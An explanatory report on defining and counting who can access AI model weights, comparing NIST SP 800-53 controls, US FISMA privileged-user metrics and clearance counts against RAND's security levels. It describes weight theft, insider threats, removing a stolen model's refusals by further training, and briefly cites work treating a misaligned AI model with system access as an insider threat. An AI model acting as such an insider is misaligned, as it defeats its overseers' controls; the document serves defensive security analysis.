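# Counting who can access AI model weights: privileged-user definitions in NIST SP 800-53, PCI DSS and nuclear security rules

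## What a count of people with weight access would measure

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. When a chatbot answers a question, it multiplies and adds using billions of these numbers, and their values determine the answer. The weights are stored as ordinary files, which run to terabytes for the most capable current models, known in the industry as frontier models. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without its developer.

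AI developers say they limit who can reach their model weights, but they share no rule for who counts as having access. A count of fifty people at one company may therefore mean something quite different from the same count at another. US federal computer security, the payment card industry and the nuclear industry each already define which people have special access. Their definitions are worth borrowing if they would produce counts that outsiders can compare between companies and auditors can check.

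Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By 2026, the cost of training a frontier model had grown to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The developer also doesn't monitor what a stolen copy does, and a little further training can remove the model's learned refusals.

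How often this has happened also depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but RAND counted at least one leak, arguably two, in which a model among the best of its time got out for good. Insiders have taken other AI secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty* describes trial evidence that an engineer named Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network while he worked there. Terabytes of weights are harder to carry out unnoticed than documents, which is one reason to think weights can be guarded.

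### RAND's levels and the argument over numbers

The question of how many people should have access goes back largely to the 2024 study. RAND sorted defences into five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop:

- SL1 can probably stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who try the same attack on everyone.
- SL2 can probably stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
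- SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which RAND considered unachievable in 2024.

The number of people with access becomes relevant at SL3. The SL2 benchmark excludes insiders from its threat model and allows the whole relevant development team to access sensitive assets. From SL3 on, the developer must also guard against its own staff, and reducing the number of people with authorised access becomes one of the main defences.

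The levels draw on interviews with government security staff, industry security specialists, people from frontier AI companies and experts on insider threats. (The study's conclusion gives 31 interviewees, but its methodology chapter gives 32, which matches the breakdown there.) The interviewees disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts authorised access aggressively, for example "to the low tens". Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

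RAND did not settle the dispute, but its SL3 benchmark limits the number of people with each type of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Only 20 may make copies. The two camps may therefore be somewhat closer than they sound. An expert who wants "the low tens" for copying could accept a hundred users of a restricted interface, and an expert who thinks the low tens infeasible may have been counting those users. The study does not say which kind of access each side meant.

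The number of people with access matters because an attacker could bribe, threaten or impersonate any of them. Sella Nevo, who led the study, gave a numerical example in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Suppose fifty employees can read the full weights, and a chief executive is 98% sure that each of them won't leak them. If each decides independently, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36% (Nevo said 37%), so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds. With twenty such employees, the chance of a leak falls to about a third.

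The estimate is somewhat simplistic, as Nevo said. It is very sensitive to how trustworthy each person is, which nobody can measure. At 99.9% per person, fifty people give a risk of about 5%. The estimate also assumes full read access, which is why Nevo wanted companies to harden their interfaces as well as shorten their lists of people with access. He thought hundreds of people still had access even at the labs that took security most seriously, and he granted that many of them needed it for their work, which includes building models, running the infrastructure and studying how the models work inside.

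A count of people with weight access measures exposure to insiders and to outsiders who steal an insider's login, not security as a whole. RAND listed 38 ways to attack weights, and a developer that limits access to twenty trusted employees may still lose its weights through an unknown software flaw or tampered hardware.

Later publications have done little to develop the number. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to the techniques behind AI progress, which are held in people's heads as well as in files. It kept the five levels for weights, renamed WSL1 to WSL5, and again found that experts disagree about how much productivity to give up for security. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends that only authorised personnel have access to the weights but gives no number. The EU's code of practice and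 the proposed SL5 Standard have their own wording on access.

The missing definition has drawn some criticism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of developers' published safety policies, marked one policy down partly because it promised to limit unauthorised access without giving much detail on what counts as unauthorised. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, the caps of 100, 50 and 20 should already apply to them, but an outsider trying to confirm this would first have to ask what each company was counting.

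### One company, seven counts

A hypothetical company announces that fifty people have access to its model weights. This is true because the access list for its newest model has fifty employees on it. The company could also have given these other numbers, which are equally true.

| What the company counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Employees on today's access list for the newest model | 50 |
| Employees and contractors with access to that model today | 58 |
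| Accounts that those 58 people hold | 71 |
| Those accounts plus the ones that belong to software | 90 |
| People who could reach the weights today, listed or not | 74 |
| Employees and contractors who had access at any time this year | 91 |
| Employees and contractors with access to any of the company's models today | 160 |

The number of privileged accounts, meaning logins with rights that ordinary logins lack, may differ from the number of people who can use them. One person may have separate accounts for daily work and emergencies, or a group may share a single login, although RAND forbids sharing even at SL1. The RAND study uses both units. It allows 100 people to use the interface with restricted output, but where it describes that kind of interface, it suggests a hard limit on accounts, such as 50.

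Whether to count people or accounts depends on the threat. The number of people matters for bribery and blackmail, while the number of accounts matters for how quickly someone could steal a model. In RAND's example, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte of data a month. At that rate, removing a one-terabyte model would take about 83 years with one account and 20 months with fifty, whether fifty conspirators hold those accounts or a single intruder has stolen the passwords.

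Some accounts have no person behind them. The AI lab described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies its weight controls to both employees and "privileged identities", and its coding agents (AI models that write and run software) can use some of its internal systems. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) goes further and treats an AI model with access to an organisation's systems as a possible insider threat, much like a member of staff. A count of people leaves all of these out, which may be fine if the company says so.

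The fifth row of the table, with its 74 people, raises a harder problem, because authorised access can differ from effective access. Authorised access is what the organisation has granted on record, while effective access is whatever a person could obtain, whether or not it was granted. An administrator who runs the login system may have no permission to open the weights but be able to give herself that permission in a minute. An engineer who can edit the interface's code is in a similar position, so RAND classes changes to that code as sensitive, alongside access to the weights themselves.

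Untracked copies of the weights widen the gap between authorised and effective access. At SL2, RAND allows for the possibility that researchers have made untracked copies on other servers, and a FAR.AI talk, *Security*, mentions weights that remain on researchers' laptops. Anyone who can open such a laptop has effective access but won't appear on any list because of it. Access can also spread through contractors. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, access that Anthropic had given to a contractor reportedly let an unauthorised group use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The group did not reach the weights, but a list of authorised users would still have missed the group.

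Effective access is closer to what a worried outsider wants to know, but it has no natural cutoff. With enough time and skill, a great many people could reach almost anything, so somebody has to decide how much effort still counts as "access". They also have to decide whether to count a person who needs a colleague's approval. Under SL3, for example, nobody can copy the full weights alone, not even the 20 people allowed to copy them, because several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy.

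### Five tests for a definition

Any definition of access, wherever it comes from, has to answer five questions before its counts can mean much.

1. Who sets the boundary? If each company draws the line for itself, two companies with identical staff and systems can truthfully report different numbers. RAND saw this problem in general security frameworks, which have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. That suits a firm that risks only its own money. It works less well when the public bears part of the risk. A boundary set from outside is easier to compare, though it may fit some companies' systems badly.

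2. What unit does the count use? It could be people, accounts, job roles or software processes. A definition can use more than one, as long as it does not add them together. It should also say whether contractors and the staff of cloud providers are in.

3. What degree of access qualifies? In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo pointed out that in some sense everybody has access to the weights of a public chatbot, through a very limited interface. At the other end are the few people who can copy the files. A definition needs a line somewhere between the two, and it has to place the administrators who cannot read the weights but decide who can.

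4. What date or period applies? This matters more as security improves. At SL3 nobody keeps access permanently, and permissions lapse unless someone renews them. A company that hands out access for a week at a time could report a very low number on any given day and a high one for the year.

5. What evidence could an outsider check? RAND's lower levels would already leave useful records: an inventory of which individuals, devices and services hold which permissions, and a log, closed to later editing, of which account touched the weights and when. The inventory shows who was allowed in and the log shows who went in. Neither reveals a route that the company does not know about. For that an auditor would need something like a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in.

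The older rules answer these questions in three ways. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, uses a function-based definition, which counts people by the security or administrative functions they may perform. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, uses a data-based definition, which counts people by their access to a named kind of data, in this case card data, and the systems around it. US nuclear rules use an ability-based definition, which counts people by what their job would let them do, such as steal nuclear material.

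## NIST SP 800-53: privileged users defined by security functions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems. Federal agencies must use it for most of their systems, and companies may choose to use it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is the fifth revision. The current release, 5.2.0 (NIST, 2025), mostly concerns software updates and does not change the access rules.

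NIST calls each safeguard a control and gives it a code. AC-6, for example, is the sixth control in the access control family, and AC-6(5) is an enhancement, which adds to AC-6 or makes it stricter. The *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, lists 1,014 active controls and enhancements in 20 families. Only about a dozen of these matter for counting who has access.

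### Who is a privileged user?

NIST's glossary defines a *privileged user* as someone authorised, and therefore trusted, to perform "security-relevant functions" that ordinary users may not perform. It lists "root user" and "superuser" as synonyms, which are the traditional names for the account with full control of a computer. It defines a *privileged account* as a "system account with the authorizations of a privileged user."

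The definition depends on what a user is authorised to do, so an administrator whose job is to grant permissions is a privileged user even if she has never granted herself any. An engineer who has found a way around the login system isn't one, because nobody authorised her to bypass it.

The glossary doesn't list the functions that make someone privileged, but NIST gives some examples in SP 800-171, a related standard for companies that hold sensitive government information. The examples quoted in *AC.L2-3.1.7*, a page by the compliance firm Truyo, include creating accounts, checking a system's integrity, installing patches and managing encryption keys. These are all ways of running or protecting a system, and none involves reading a valuable file.

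### How the controls produce a list

An organisation that follows the catalogue starts with AC-2, on account management. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* reproduces the current wording. The organisation decides which types of account to allow and appoints account managers. It specifies who may use the system, which groups and roles those users belong to, and which privileges each account carries. It must also have each new account approved and tell the account managers when a user leaves, changes jobs or no longer needs access.

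The result is a register of every account, ordinary or privileged. An auditor could use it to count accounts or people, but the totals may differ because AC-2 allows shared accounts if the organisation has a process for changing the password when somebody leaves the group.

AC-2(7) requires the organisation to manage the privileged accounts in the register through roles or attributes (facts about a user, such as department or clearance), monitor who holds privileged roles or attributes, and revoke access that is no longer appropriate. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2(7) Privileged User Accounts* (2025), a policy based on the control, describes privileged roles as "organization-defined" and gives key management, account management, database administration, system and network administration, and web administration as examples. Database administrators are on this list because they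 run the database, though they can usually read everything in it too.

AC-6 sets out the principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the access that an assigned task requires. It applies equally to software acting on a user's behalf. Several of its enhancements help with counting:

- AC-6(1) requires the organisation to name the people or roles that may use its security functions and see its security-relevant information, which means things like firewall rules and key-management data.
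- AC-6(5) restricts privileged accounts to people or roles that the organisation names.
- AC-6(7) requires a regular review of whether users still need their privileges, followed by the removal of any they don't need.
- AC-6(9) requires a log of every use of a privileged function.

Another enhancement, AC-6(2), requires privileged users to use an ordinary account for ordinary work. In an organisation that follows this rule, each administrator will have at least two accounts, only one of which is privileged. A count of all the administrators' accounts will therefore be at least twice the number of administrators.

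PE-2, from the physical protection family, produces a separate list. According to FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)*, the organisation must keep an approved list of people who may enter the facility that houses the system, review it, and remove those who no longer need to enter. The control covers employees and visitors, but people with permanent credentials don't count as visitors, according to the NIST guidance reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PE-02 Physical Access Authorizations*. An optional enhancement, PE-2(3), limits unescorted access to people with a clearance, a formal authorisation or a need for all the information in the system.

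PE-2 is the closest of these controls to a head count, because its list consists of individuals and the rule for who belongs on it is fairly clear. But it is a poor count of people with access to the weights. It would include guards and electricians who have no login and leave out an administrator who works from home. If the developer rents space in someone else's data centre, the landlord probably keeps the list. People who can physically reach the servers matter, since one of them might carry off a drive, but adding them to the privileged users would count many administrators twice.

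None of these controls requires an organisation to publish a total, although US agencies have reported totals of their privileged users.

### Two companies fill in the blanks

Many of the controls contain blanks, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters. AC-6(5) has one blank and restricts privileged accounts to "organization-defined personnel or roles". AC-6(7) has two, one for how often the organisation reviews user privileges and one for the roles or classes of user the review covers.

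NIST controls have two kinds of blank for an organisation to fill in. A selection offers a list of options, such as the choice between roles and attributes in AC-2(7). An assignment gives the organisation "complete flexibility" over the value, although a law or regulation may dictate it. Both blanks in AC-6(7) and the one in AC-6(5) are assignments, and whatever the organisation writes in them becomes part of the control.

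Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, have identical staff and identical systems. Nobody belongs to more than one of the groups below.

| Group | People | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and network administrators | 8 | Privileged | Privileged |
| Administrators of the login system | 3 | Privileged | Privileged |
| Managers of encryption keys | 2 | Privileged | Privileged |
| Engineers who deploy code to the weight servers | 12 | Ordinary | Privileged |
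| Researchers who can read the weight files | 40 | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Total privileged users | | 13 | 25 |

Alder fills in the blank in AC-6(5) with "administrators of servers, networks and logins, and managers of encryption keys". Birch writes the same and adds "engineers who deploy code to the weight servers". Alder treats deploying code as ordinary engineering, while Birch considers it a security function because the code on those servers determines what can leave them. RAND treats changes to interface code as sensitive for the same reason. Birch has the better argument, but the catalogue permits Alder's definition too.

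For AC-6(7), Alder writes that it will review "administrators of servers, networks and logins" once a year. Birch will review "all holders of privileged accounts" every three months. If each company publishes the number from its latest review, Alder's total falls to 11, because its review leaves out the two key managers, and Birch's stays at 25. Less frequent reviews can also leave errors in the count for longer. If an administrator at Alder moves to another team in February and nobody removes her rights, she may stay in the count until the following January, whereas Birch would probably catch the same mistake by spring.

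The companies could differ in other ways and still comply. STIG Viewer's *Privileged Accounts*, a reference page with NIST's discussion of AC-6(5), notes that an organisation may restrict local accounts, which work on one machine, differently from domain accounts, which work across a network. An engineer who administers her own laptop might count as a privileged user at only one of the companies. A single company may also complete the same control differently for different systems. Birch could use its long list for the servers where it trains models and a shorter one for those that handle customer requests.

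NIST warns organisations that rely on a control run by somebody else not to assume that two controls are the same because they have the same code. It advises them to check how the blanks were filled in. The same advice applies to anyone comparing Alder's 13 with Birch's 25, because the two numbers can't be used to tell which company has more people near its weights without knowing how each company filled in the blanks.

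### Whether anyone else fills them in

NIST publishes three baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. AC-6(5) and AC-6(7) belong to the moderate and high baselines, according to STIG Viewer and its companion page, *Review of User Privileges*. PE-2 belongs to all three. A baseline determines which controls apply, but each organisation fills in their details, so two companies on the high baseline could still report counts of 13 and 25.

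FedRAMP, which had many cloud companies to compare, used to go further and write its own values into most of the blanks. *AC-6(7) Review of User Privileges (M)(H)*, a copy of the earlier rules from the software vendor Cloudaware, requires a review "at a minimum, annually" of "all users with privileges". Under that wording, Alder would have had to include its key managers.

The old rules still didn't settle who was privileged. "All users with privileges" depends on what each company counts as a privilege. FedRAMP also left the blank in AC-6(5) unfilled, according to Cloudaware's *AC-6(5) Privileged Accounts (M)(H)*. Even at its strictest, FedRAMP set how often companies had to check their lists of privileged users but let them decide who went on the lists.

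FedRAMP has since given up most of that control. Its *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), published in June, announced that the programme was removing the vast majority of its values. The two main reasons it gave were that the values pushed companies to build special versions of their services for the government, and that companies tended to promise only the minimum. If the rule required something every 30 days, companies promised every 30 days, even when they did it daily for their commercial service.

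Cloud companies must now choose their own values and document them for FedRAMP and the agencies to review. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the new rules took effect on 4 July 2026, and enforcement begins after 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new certifications of this type in June 2027, as it moves to a scheme called 20x.

FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* sets no values for AC-6(5) and AC-6(7) but keeps two for AC-6(1). It defines the security functions as "all functions not publicly accessible" and the security-relevant information as all such information "not publicly available". Read literally, the first definition is very broad and might even cover opening a weight file. But it fills a blank about security functions, so a company could reasonably read it as covering only security functions that the public can't use. The guidance also doesn't specify which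 individuals and roles may have access.

FedRAMP's complaint about minimums is a good one for blanks that hold a frequency, because a company can treat "every 30 days" as a target and do no better. It is much weaker for blanks that define who counts as privileged, since a shared definition sets no target and only fixes what a company's count of privileged users means. FedRAMP's experience is therefore not much of an argument against a common definition for model weights, although it does suggest that companies would find one inconvenient.

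### What an assessor checks

NIST (2022) describes SP 800-53A, the companion volume to SP 800-53, as a set of procedures for verifying that an organisation's controls are in place, meet their objectives and achieve the desired results. Assessors can examine something, such as a policy, a system design or a list of accounts, by reviewing or observing it. They can interview the people responsible. They can also test a safeguard by operating it under set conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one. *800-53a*, an online copy of the text, explains that assessors may apply these methods to documents, hardware and software, the protective work that people do, and the people themselves.

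At Alder, an assessor might begin with the completed AC-6(5) and list every account in the login system with administrator rights. She could interview a few administrators about how they grant and remove those rights, then log in as an ordinary user and try to create an account, which should fail. If the list has 14 accounts for 13 people, and the extra one belongs to someone who left in March, she has found a fault and Alder would have to remove the account.

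The assessor would not report the twelve engineers who deploy code, because NIST has assessors judge a control against its completed wording, and Alder's wording leaves those engineers out. The same assessor could correctly confirm 13 privileged users at Alder and 25 at Birch. She might tell Alder that its list is unwisely short, but that would be advice about risk rather than a finding against the control.

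Checking an organisation's lists is therefore fairly easy under SP 800-53, and a reader can have some confidence in a total that an assessor has confirmed. It helps to know who the assessor was, because organisations can use the SP 800-53A procedures to assess themselves as well as for independent assessment by a third party (NIST, 2021). FedRAMP requires independent assessments. It also requires annual assessment of some controls, including AC-2, AC-2(7) and AC-6(5), but its current guidance sets no annual requirement for AC-6(7), the review of privileges, or AC-6(9), the log of their use.

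### Researchers who read, administrators who don't

The 40 researchers at Alder and Birch can open the weight files, but neither company counts them as privileged users. NIST defines privileged users by the security functions they are authorized to perform. A researcher who loads a model to study how it works creates no accounts, manages no keys and changes no security settings, so she may well be an ordinary user. A network administrator is privileged even if he has never opened a weight file.

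Administrators are worth counting because they may be able to grant themselves access to the weights or switch off an alarm that would have detected someone else's access. A definition based on security functions therefore includes some of the effective access that a list of approved weight users would miss, though it still misses untracked copies.

Leaving out the researchers is a serious omission if the count is supposed to measure exposure to insiders. If each person has a 98% chance of being trustworthy, as in Sella Nevo's example, there is about a 23% chance that at least one of Alder's 13 privileged users leaks the weights. Including the 40 researchers raises that to about 66%. These percentages depend on the 98% assumption, but most of the risk in this example comes from people whom Alder truthfully describes as ordinary users.

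RAND's SL3 caps show the same mismatch, because they apply to people who use the weights, most of whom might perform no security function. A developer could report 13 privileged users under SP 800-53 and still exceed every cap.

A company can still declare weight reading to be a privileged role, since the catalogue lets organisations define their own privileged roles. Some of NIST's other wording also encourages a broad reading. According to NIST's explanation on STIG Viewer, AC-6(5) keeps day-to-day users away from "privileged information" as well as privileged functions. CSF Tools' *03.01.06*, a reference page for SP 800-171, describes privileged accounts as those with elevated rights to resources that other accounts can't reach. Another NIST glossary entry, *privileged access account holder*, gives "special access to software applications" as an example. Weight files on a locked server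 fit all of these descriptions.

Suppose Birch takes the advice and creates a role called "weight reader". The 40 researchers then come under AC-6(5), so Birch must name them or their role and include them in its quarterly review. If Birch treats opening the files as a privileged function, AC-6(9) requires a log entry each time somebody opens them. These are real improvements that a security team might want even if nobody needed a count.

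The new role fits a little awkwardly with AC-6(2), which requires people with access to security functions to use an ordinary account for everything else. If reading weights is not a security function, a researcher who also holds some administrative right should read them from an ordinary account, which is the opposite of what Birch intended. Birch can avoid this only by listing weight reading as a security function as well, which stretches the term to cover something Birch wants to protect for another reason.

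A more direct control in the catalogue, AC-3(11), restricts access to data repositories that hold types of information the organisation names. Birch could name "model weights" and restrict access to the files without classifying anyone as a privileged user. However, none of FedRAMP's baselines includes AC-3(11), so a company could meet even the strictest baseline without using it.

Classifying people who can read the weights as privileged users helps security more than it helps comparisons between companies. Birch's total rises from 25 to 65, while Alder, with the same staff and the same files, still reports 13. Birch, the more careful company, appears to have five times as many people with special access. A developer that expected outsiders to rank it by this number would have some reason to keep its definition narrow, and could do so without lying or giving an assessor anything to correct.

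Publishing the completed controls beside the totals would show readers that Birch's 65 includes researchers and Alder's 13 doesn't, though they still couldn't work out Alder's equivalent figure unless Alder published it. A regulator could set one definition for everyone, since NIST allows laws and regulations to fill in the blanks in its controls. An industry body could do much the same through an overlay, NIST's name for a version of the catalogue adapted to a particular use, and draft overlays for AI already exist. The definition would need to be precise. "Anyone who can read the weights", for example, doesn't settle whether to count a researcher who runs her code on the weights through a restricted interface and never sees the file.

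## US government head counts of privileged users and clearance holders

Alder and Birch might report comparable numbers if they had to answer the same question and leave out the same people. US federal agencies have had to do this. For several years they reported their privileged users on a shared form, and a separate law requires a yearly count of people with security clearances.

### The question on the form

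The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes the head of each federal agency responsible for protecting its computer systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, oversees that work, and each agency's chief information officer answers a standard set of questions about it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) helps run the process.

In its *FY15 CIO Annual FISMA Metrics* (2015), DHS asked agencies how many users had privileged network accounts. Agencies had to leave out unprivileged accounts and "non-user accounts", which no person is supposed to control directly, such as a login that an application uses to run. DHS defined a privileged network account as one with elevated privileges, and said such accounts typically go to system, network and database administrators and to others who control, monitor or administer systems. This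 is close to NIST's definition of a privileged user but adds job titles.

The form settled some matters that SP 800-53 leaves to each organisation. It left out software and counted people rather than accounts, so an administrator with three privileged accounts on one network counted once. DHS also defined an unprivileged account as any account that wasn't privileged. An agency that defined privilege narrowly could therefore move people to the unprivileged line but couldn't drop them from the form.

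The instructions were less clear about how to count people who worked in several places. One footnote required agencies to add up numbers across networks and components unless another footnote gave a different rule. An administrator with privileged accounts in two bureaus of the same department could therefore have been counted twice.

### How the wording changed

| Fiscal year | What agencies reported |
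|---|---|
| 2015 | Users with privileged network accounts |
| 2016 | Users with privileged network accounts; the number of those accounts; privileged accounts that no person controls; users with privileged local accounts |
| 2021 | Users with privileged network accounts; users with privileged local accounts |
| 2022 | Systems that require each type of login |

The most useful version for counting was the *FY 2016 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2015), developed by a working group chaired by OMB, DHS and the intelligence community. The form listed people, their accounts and non-user accounts on separate lines, so agencies didn't have to choose which to report and readers couldn't confuse them.

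The same form dropped database administrators from the main line's definition of a privileged network account and listed them, along with developers, in a new definition of a privileged local account, which works on a single system. An agency whose database administrators had special rights only on their own servers might have reported fewer privileged network users in 2016 than in 2015, even if nobody's access had changed. But the network definition still covered "others" with administrative duties, so another agency could have kept counting its database administrators as before.

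OMB and CISA's *FY 2021 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2020) no longer included the lines for accounts. (CISA is the cybersecurity agency within DHS.) Agencies still reported both groups of people, but left out local accounts that nobody could reach over the network. That exclusion would work poorly for model weights, because RAND's SL3 benchmark puts direct work on the weights on an isolated network, so the rule might leave out some of the people who matter most. OMB and CISA strongly encouraged agencies to explain which users they had excluded and why, which is a simple way to make an odd number easier to interpret.

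The head count then disappeared from the questions on logins. In OMB and CISA's *FY 2022 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2022) and *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024), agencies reported how many of their systems required a smart card or another strong form of login. Both forms reflect a 2021 executive order that directed agencies to adopt multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password. Counting systems is a sensible way to track that policy, but it doesn't show how many people could misuse their privileges.

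### Where agencies could still differ

The meaning of *privileged* still depended on how each agency set up its accounts. *Collecting Metrics 2.7, 2.7.1, 2.7.2, 2.5*, a how-to guide for one version of the form, first has each agency identify the characteristics that make its own accounts privileged. This is typically membership in certain groups in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing logins. The agency then searches for accounts in those groups, so two agencies with different groups could both follow the guide and still count different kinds of staff.

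The rest of the guide covers how to count users when some have several accounts or share one. The agency counts individual accounts, then shared accounts, and then the distinct people who use the shared ones. Suppose 40 people hold 46 individual privileged accounts, and 10 people use another three shared accounts. If six of those 10 also have individual accounts, the agency has 44 privileged users. Counting accounts instead would give 49, and adding the two groups of people would give 50 because it counts those six people twice.

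Agencies also had a reason to prefer a narrow definition. The 2015 form set a target for 100% of privileged users to log in with smart cards, but only 85% of everyone else. If some administrators couldn't use the cards, an agency would have come closer to its targets by classifying them as ordinary users. Nothing here shows that any agency did so, but AI developers would have the same incentive if outsiders ranked them by their counts.

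Alder and Birch would probably report more similar counts on the 2016 form. Both would report their 11 administrators, and probably their two key managers, as privileged network users. If the 12 engineers who deploy code have elevated accounts on the weight servers, both companies should also report them on the line for local accounts, because that definition includes developers. Alder could still argue that its engineers' accounts aren't elevated. Both companies would still count the 40 researchers as ordinary users, because the form's definition of privileged users leaves them out.

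### The 2015 cybersecurity sprint

In June 2015, after hackers broke into the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, OMB launched a 30-day "cybersecurity sprint". Agencies had to look for signs of intrusion, fix critical software flaws, tighten their rules for privileged users and speed up the use of multifactor authentication. The White House's *Enhancing and Strengthening the Federal Government’s Cybersecurity* asked them to minimise the number of privileged users "to the greatest extent possible", and to limit what those users could do with their accounts and how long they could stay logged in.

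Descriptions of the sprint differed on what agencies were supposed to reduce. The White House wrote about reducing the number of privileged *users*, but a later OMB memorandum described the task as reviewing and reducing privileged user *accounts*. An agency could meet the second description by deleting spare accounts without removing any administrator's privileges.

OMB had a head count to work from. The quarterly form then in force, DHS's *Chief Information Officer Federal Information Security Modernization Act Reporting Metrics* (2015), contained the same question and exclusions as the annual one. But the results in OMB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2016) were mostly about logins and completed tasks. Use of strong authentication at civilian agencies rose from 42% to 72% during the sprint and reached 81% by mid-November. Of the 24 largest agencies, 23 finished reviewing their privileged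 users by the end of August. Defense Daily's *OMB Releases Cyber Sprint Results* reported that 14 of the 24 met OMB's authentication goals.

OMB's account of the sprint doesn't give the number of privileged users before or after it, so the size of any reduction is undocumented, as is the government-wide total for that year. The nearest figure comes from Federal Times, which reported that before the sprint more than 134,000 users could reach privileged accounts with only a username and password, which 18 major agencies allowed. That figure excludes privileged users who already had to use a stronger login, so if it is accurate, the full total was higher.

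The number of completed reviews can also overstate how much an agency checked. Under the FISMA forms for 2015 and 2016, an agency that reviewed accounts rather than people could count a person as reviewed if it had looked at any one of her privileged accounts. The rule for smart cards was stricter, because a person counted only if every one of her privileged accounts required the card.

### Whether the counts were accurate

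Agencies reported their own numbers, and there is some reason to doubt them. Route Fifty's *Tackling privileged-access security* (2018) cited a government report from that year which found that only 57% of agencies reviewed and tracked administrative privileges. An agency that doesn't track these privileges can't reliably count the people who hold them. The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the fact that 23 agencies finished their reviews in 2015, because those were the largest agencies and they may not have repeated a review they did under White House pressure.

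The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found a similar contrast between what agencies reported and what their inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, found. In GAO's *Preliminary Results Show that Agencies’ Implementation of FISMA Requirements Was Inconsistent* (2022), more agencies reported meeting their goals for managing users' access in fiscal year 2020, but inspectors general found that agencies applied security policies unevenly. According to FEDweek, a later GAO review of 23 civilian agencies found that 18 had ineffective security programmes in 2021 and 15 in 2022. Agencies and inspectors general also told GAO that some FISMA metrics didn't always evaluate those programmes accurately.

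None of this shows whether the counts of privileged users were right, because an agency can run a poor security programme and still count its administrators correctly. To test a count, an auditor would have to compare the reported number with the accounts on the agency's systems, and no such audit finding is documented here. The FISMA metrics are still good evidence that many organisations can fill in the same form.

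### Eligible for secrets, or in access to them

The count of clearance holders has a different problem, because it includes many people who have no access to classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, must report to Congress how many government employees and contractors hold clearances. In ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), people "in access" have passed an investigation and received the briefing required to see classified information. Others have passed the investigation but are "not in access". They may, for example, hold sensitive posts or support the military, and might need access at short notice, but they don't get it until they need it.

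The figures for 1 October 2019 were:

| Clearance level | In access | Eligible, not in access | Total eligible | Share not in access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 1,251,958 | 132,102 | 1,384,060 | 9.5% |
| Secret or Confidential | 1,697,798 | 1,162,079 | 2,859,877 | 40.6% |
| All levels | 2,949,756 | 1,294,181 | 4,243,937 | 30.5% |

These figures are seven years old, but they show how much the distinction can matter. Using the 4.2 million total as the number of people with access to US secrets would overstate that number by 44%. The error also varies by level, so no single correction would turn one count into the other. It is fairly small for Top Secret, but among government employees and military personnel cleared only for Secret or Confidential information, slightly more people were out of access (1,095,598) than in it (1,090,170).

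ODNI combined records from three databases and removed the duplicates instead of adding up totals from each agency, so a person who appeared in two databases should have been counted once. This method is better than FISMA's, but its accuracy depends on the records. One database had no field for whether someone was an employee or a contractor, which is the main reason about 316,000 people were categorized as "other". Some databases also couldn't distinguish a first clearance from a renewal, so ODNI's figure of 964,138 approvals in 2019 doesn't measure how many people were newly cleared.

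Better records can also change the total. According to ExecutiveGov, the number of people eligible for access to classified information fell from 4,514,576 in October 2014 to 4,249,053 a year later. The number who had access fell by only 2.1%, so most of the decline was among people who were eligible but didn't have access. ODNI linked such reductions to data-quality projects at the Defense Department, which suggests that part of the decline came from correcting old records. Eligibility fell by another 4% in 2016, but HSToday linked that decline to checks on whether people still needed access. A reader couldn't distinguish these causes from the totals alone.

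An AI developer whose access permissions expire, as at RAND's SL3, could need the same two counts. Suppose a company has approved 60 researchers to request access, and 20 of them have it today. An intruder who steals a researcher's login can use it immediately only if it belongs to one of the 20, but a spy willing to wait could bribe any of the 60 and use that person's access the next time it is granted.

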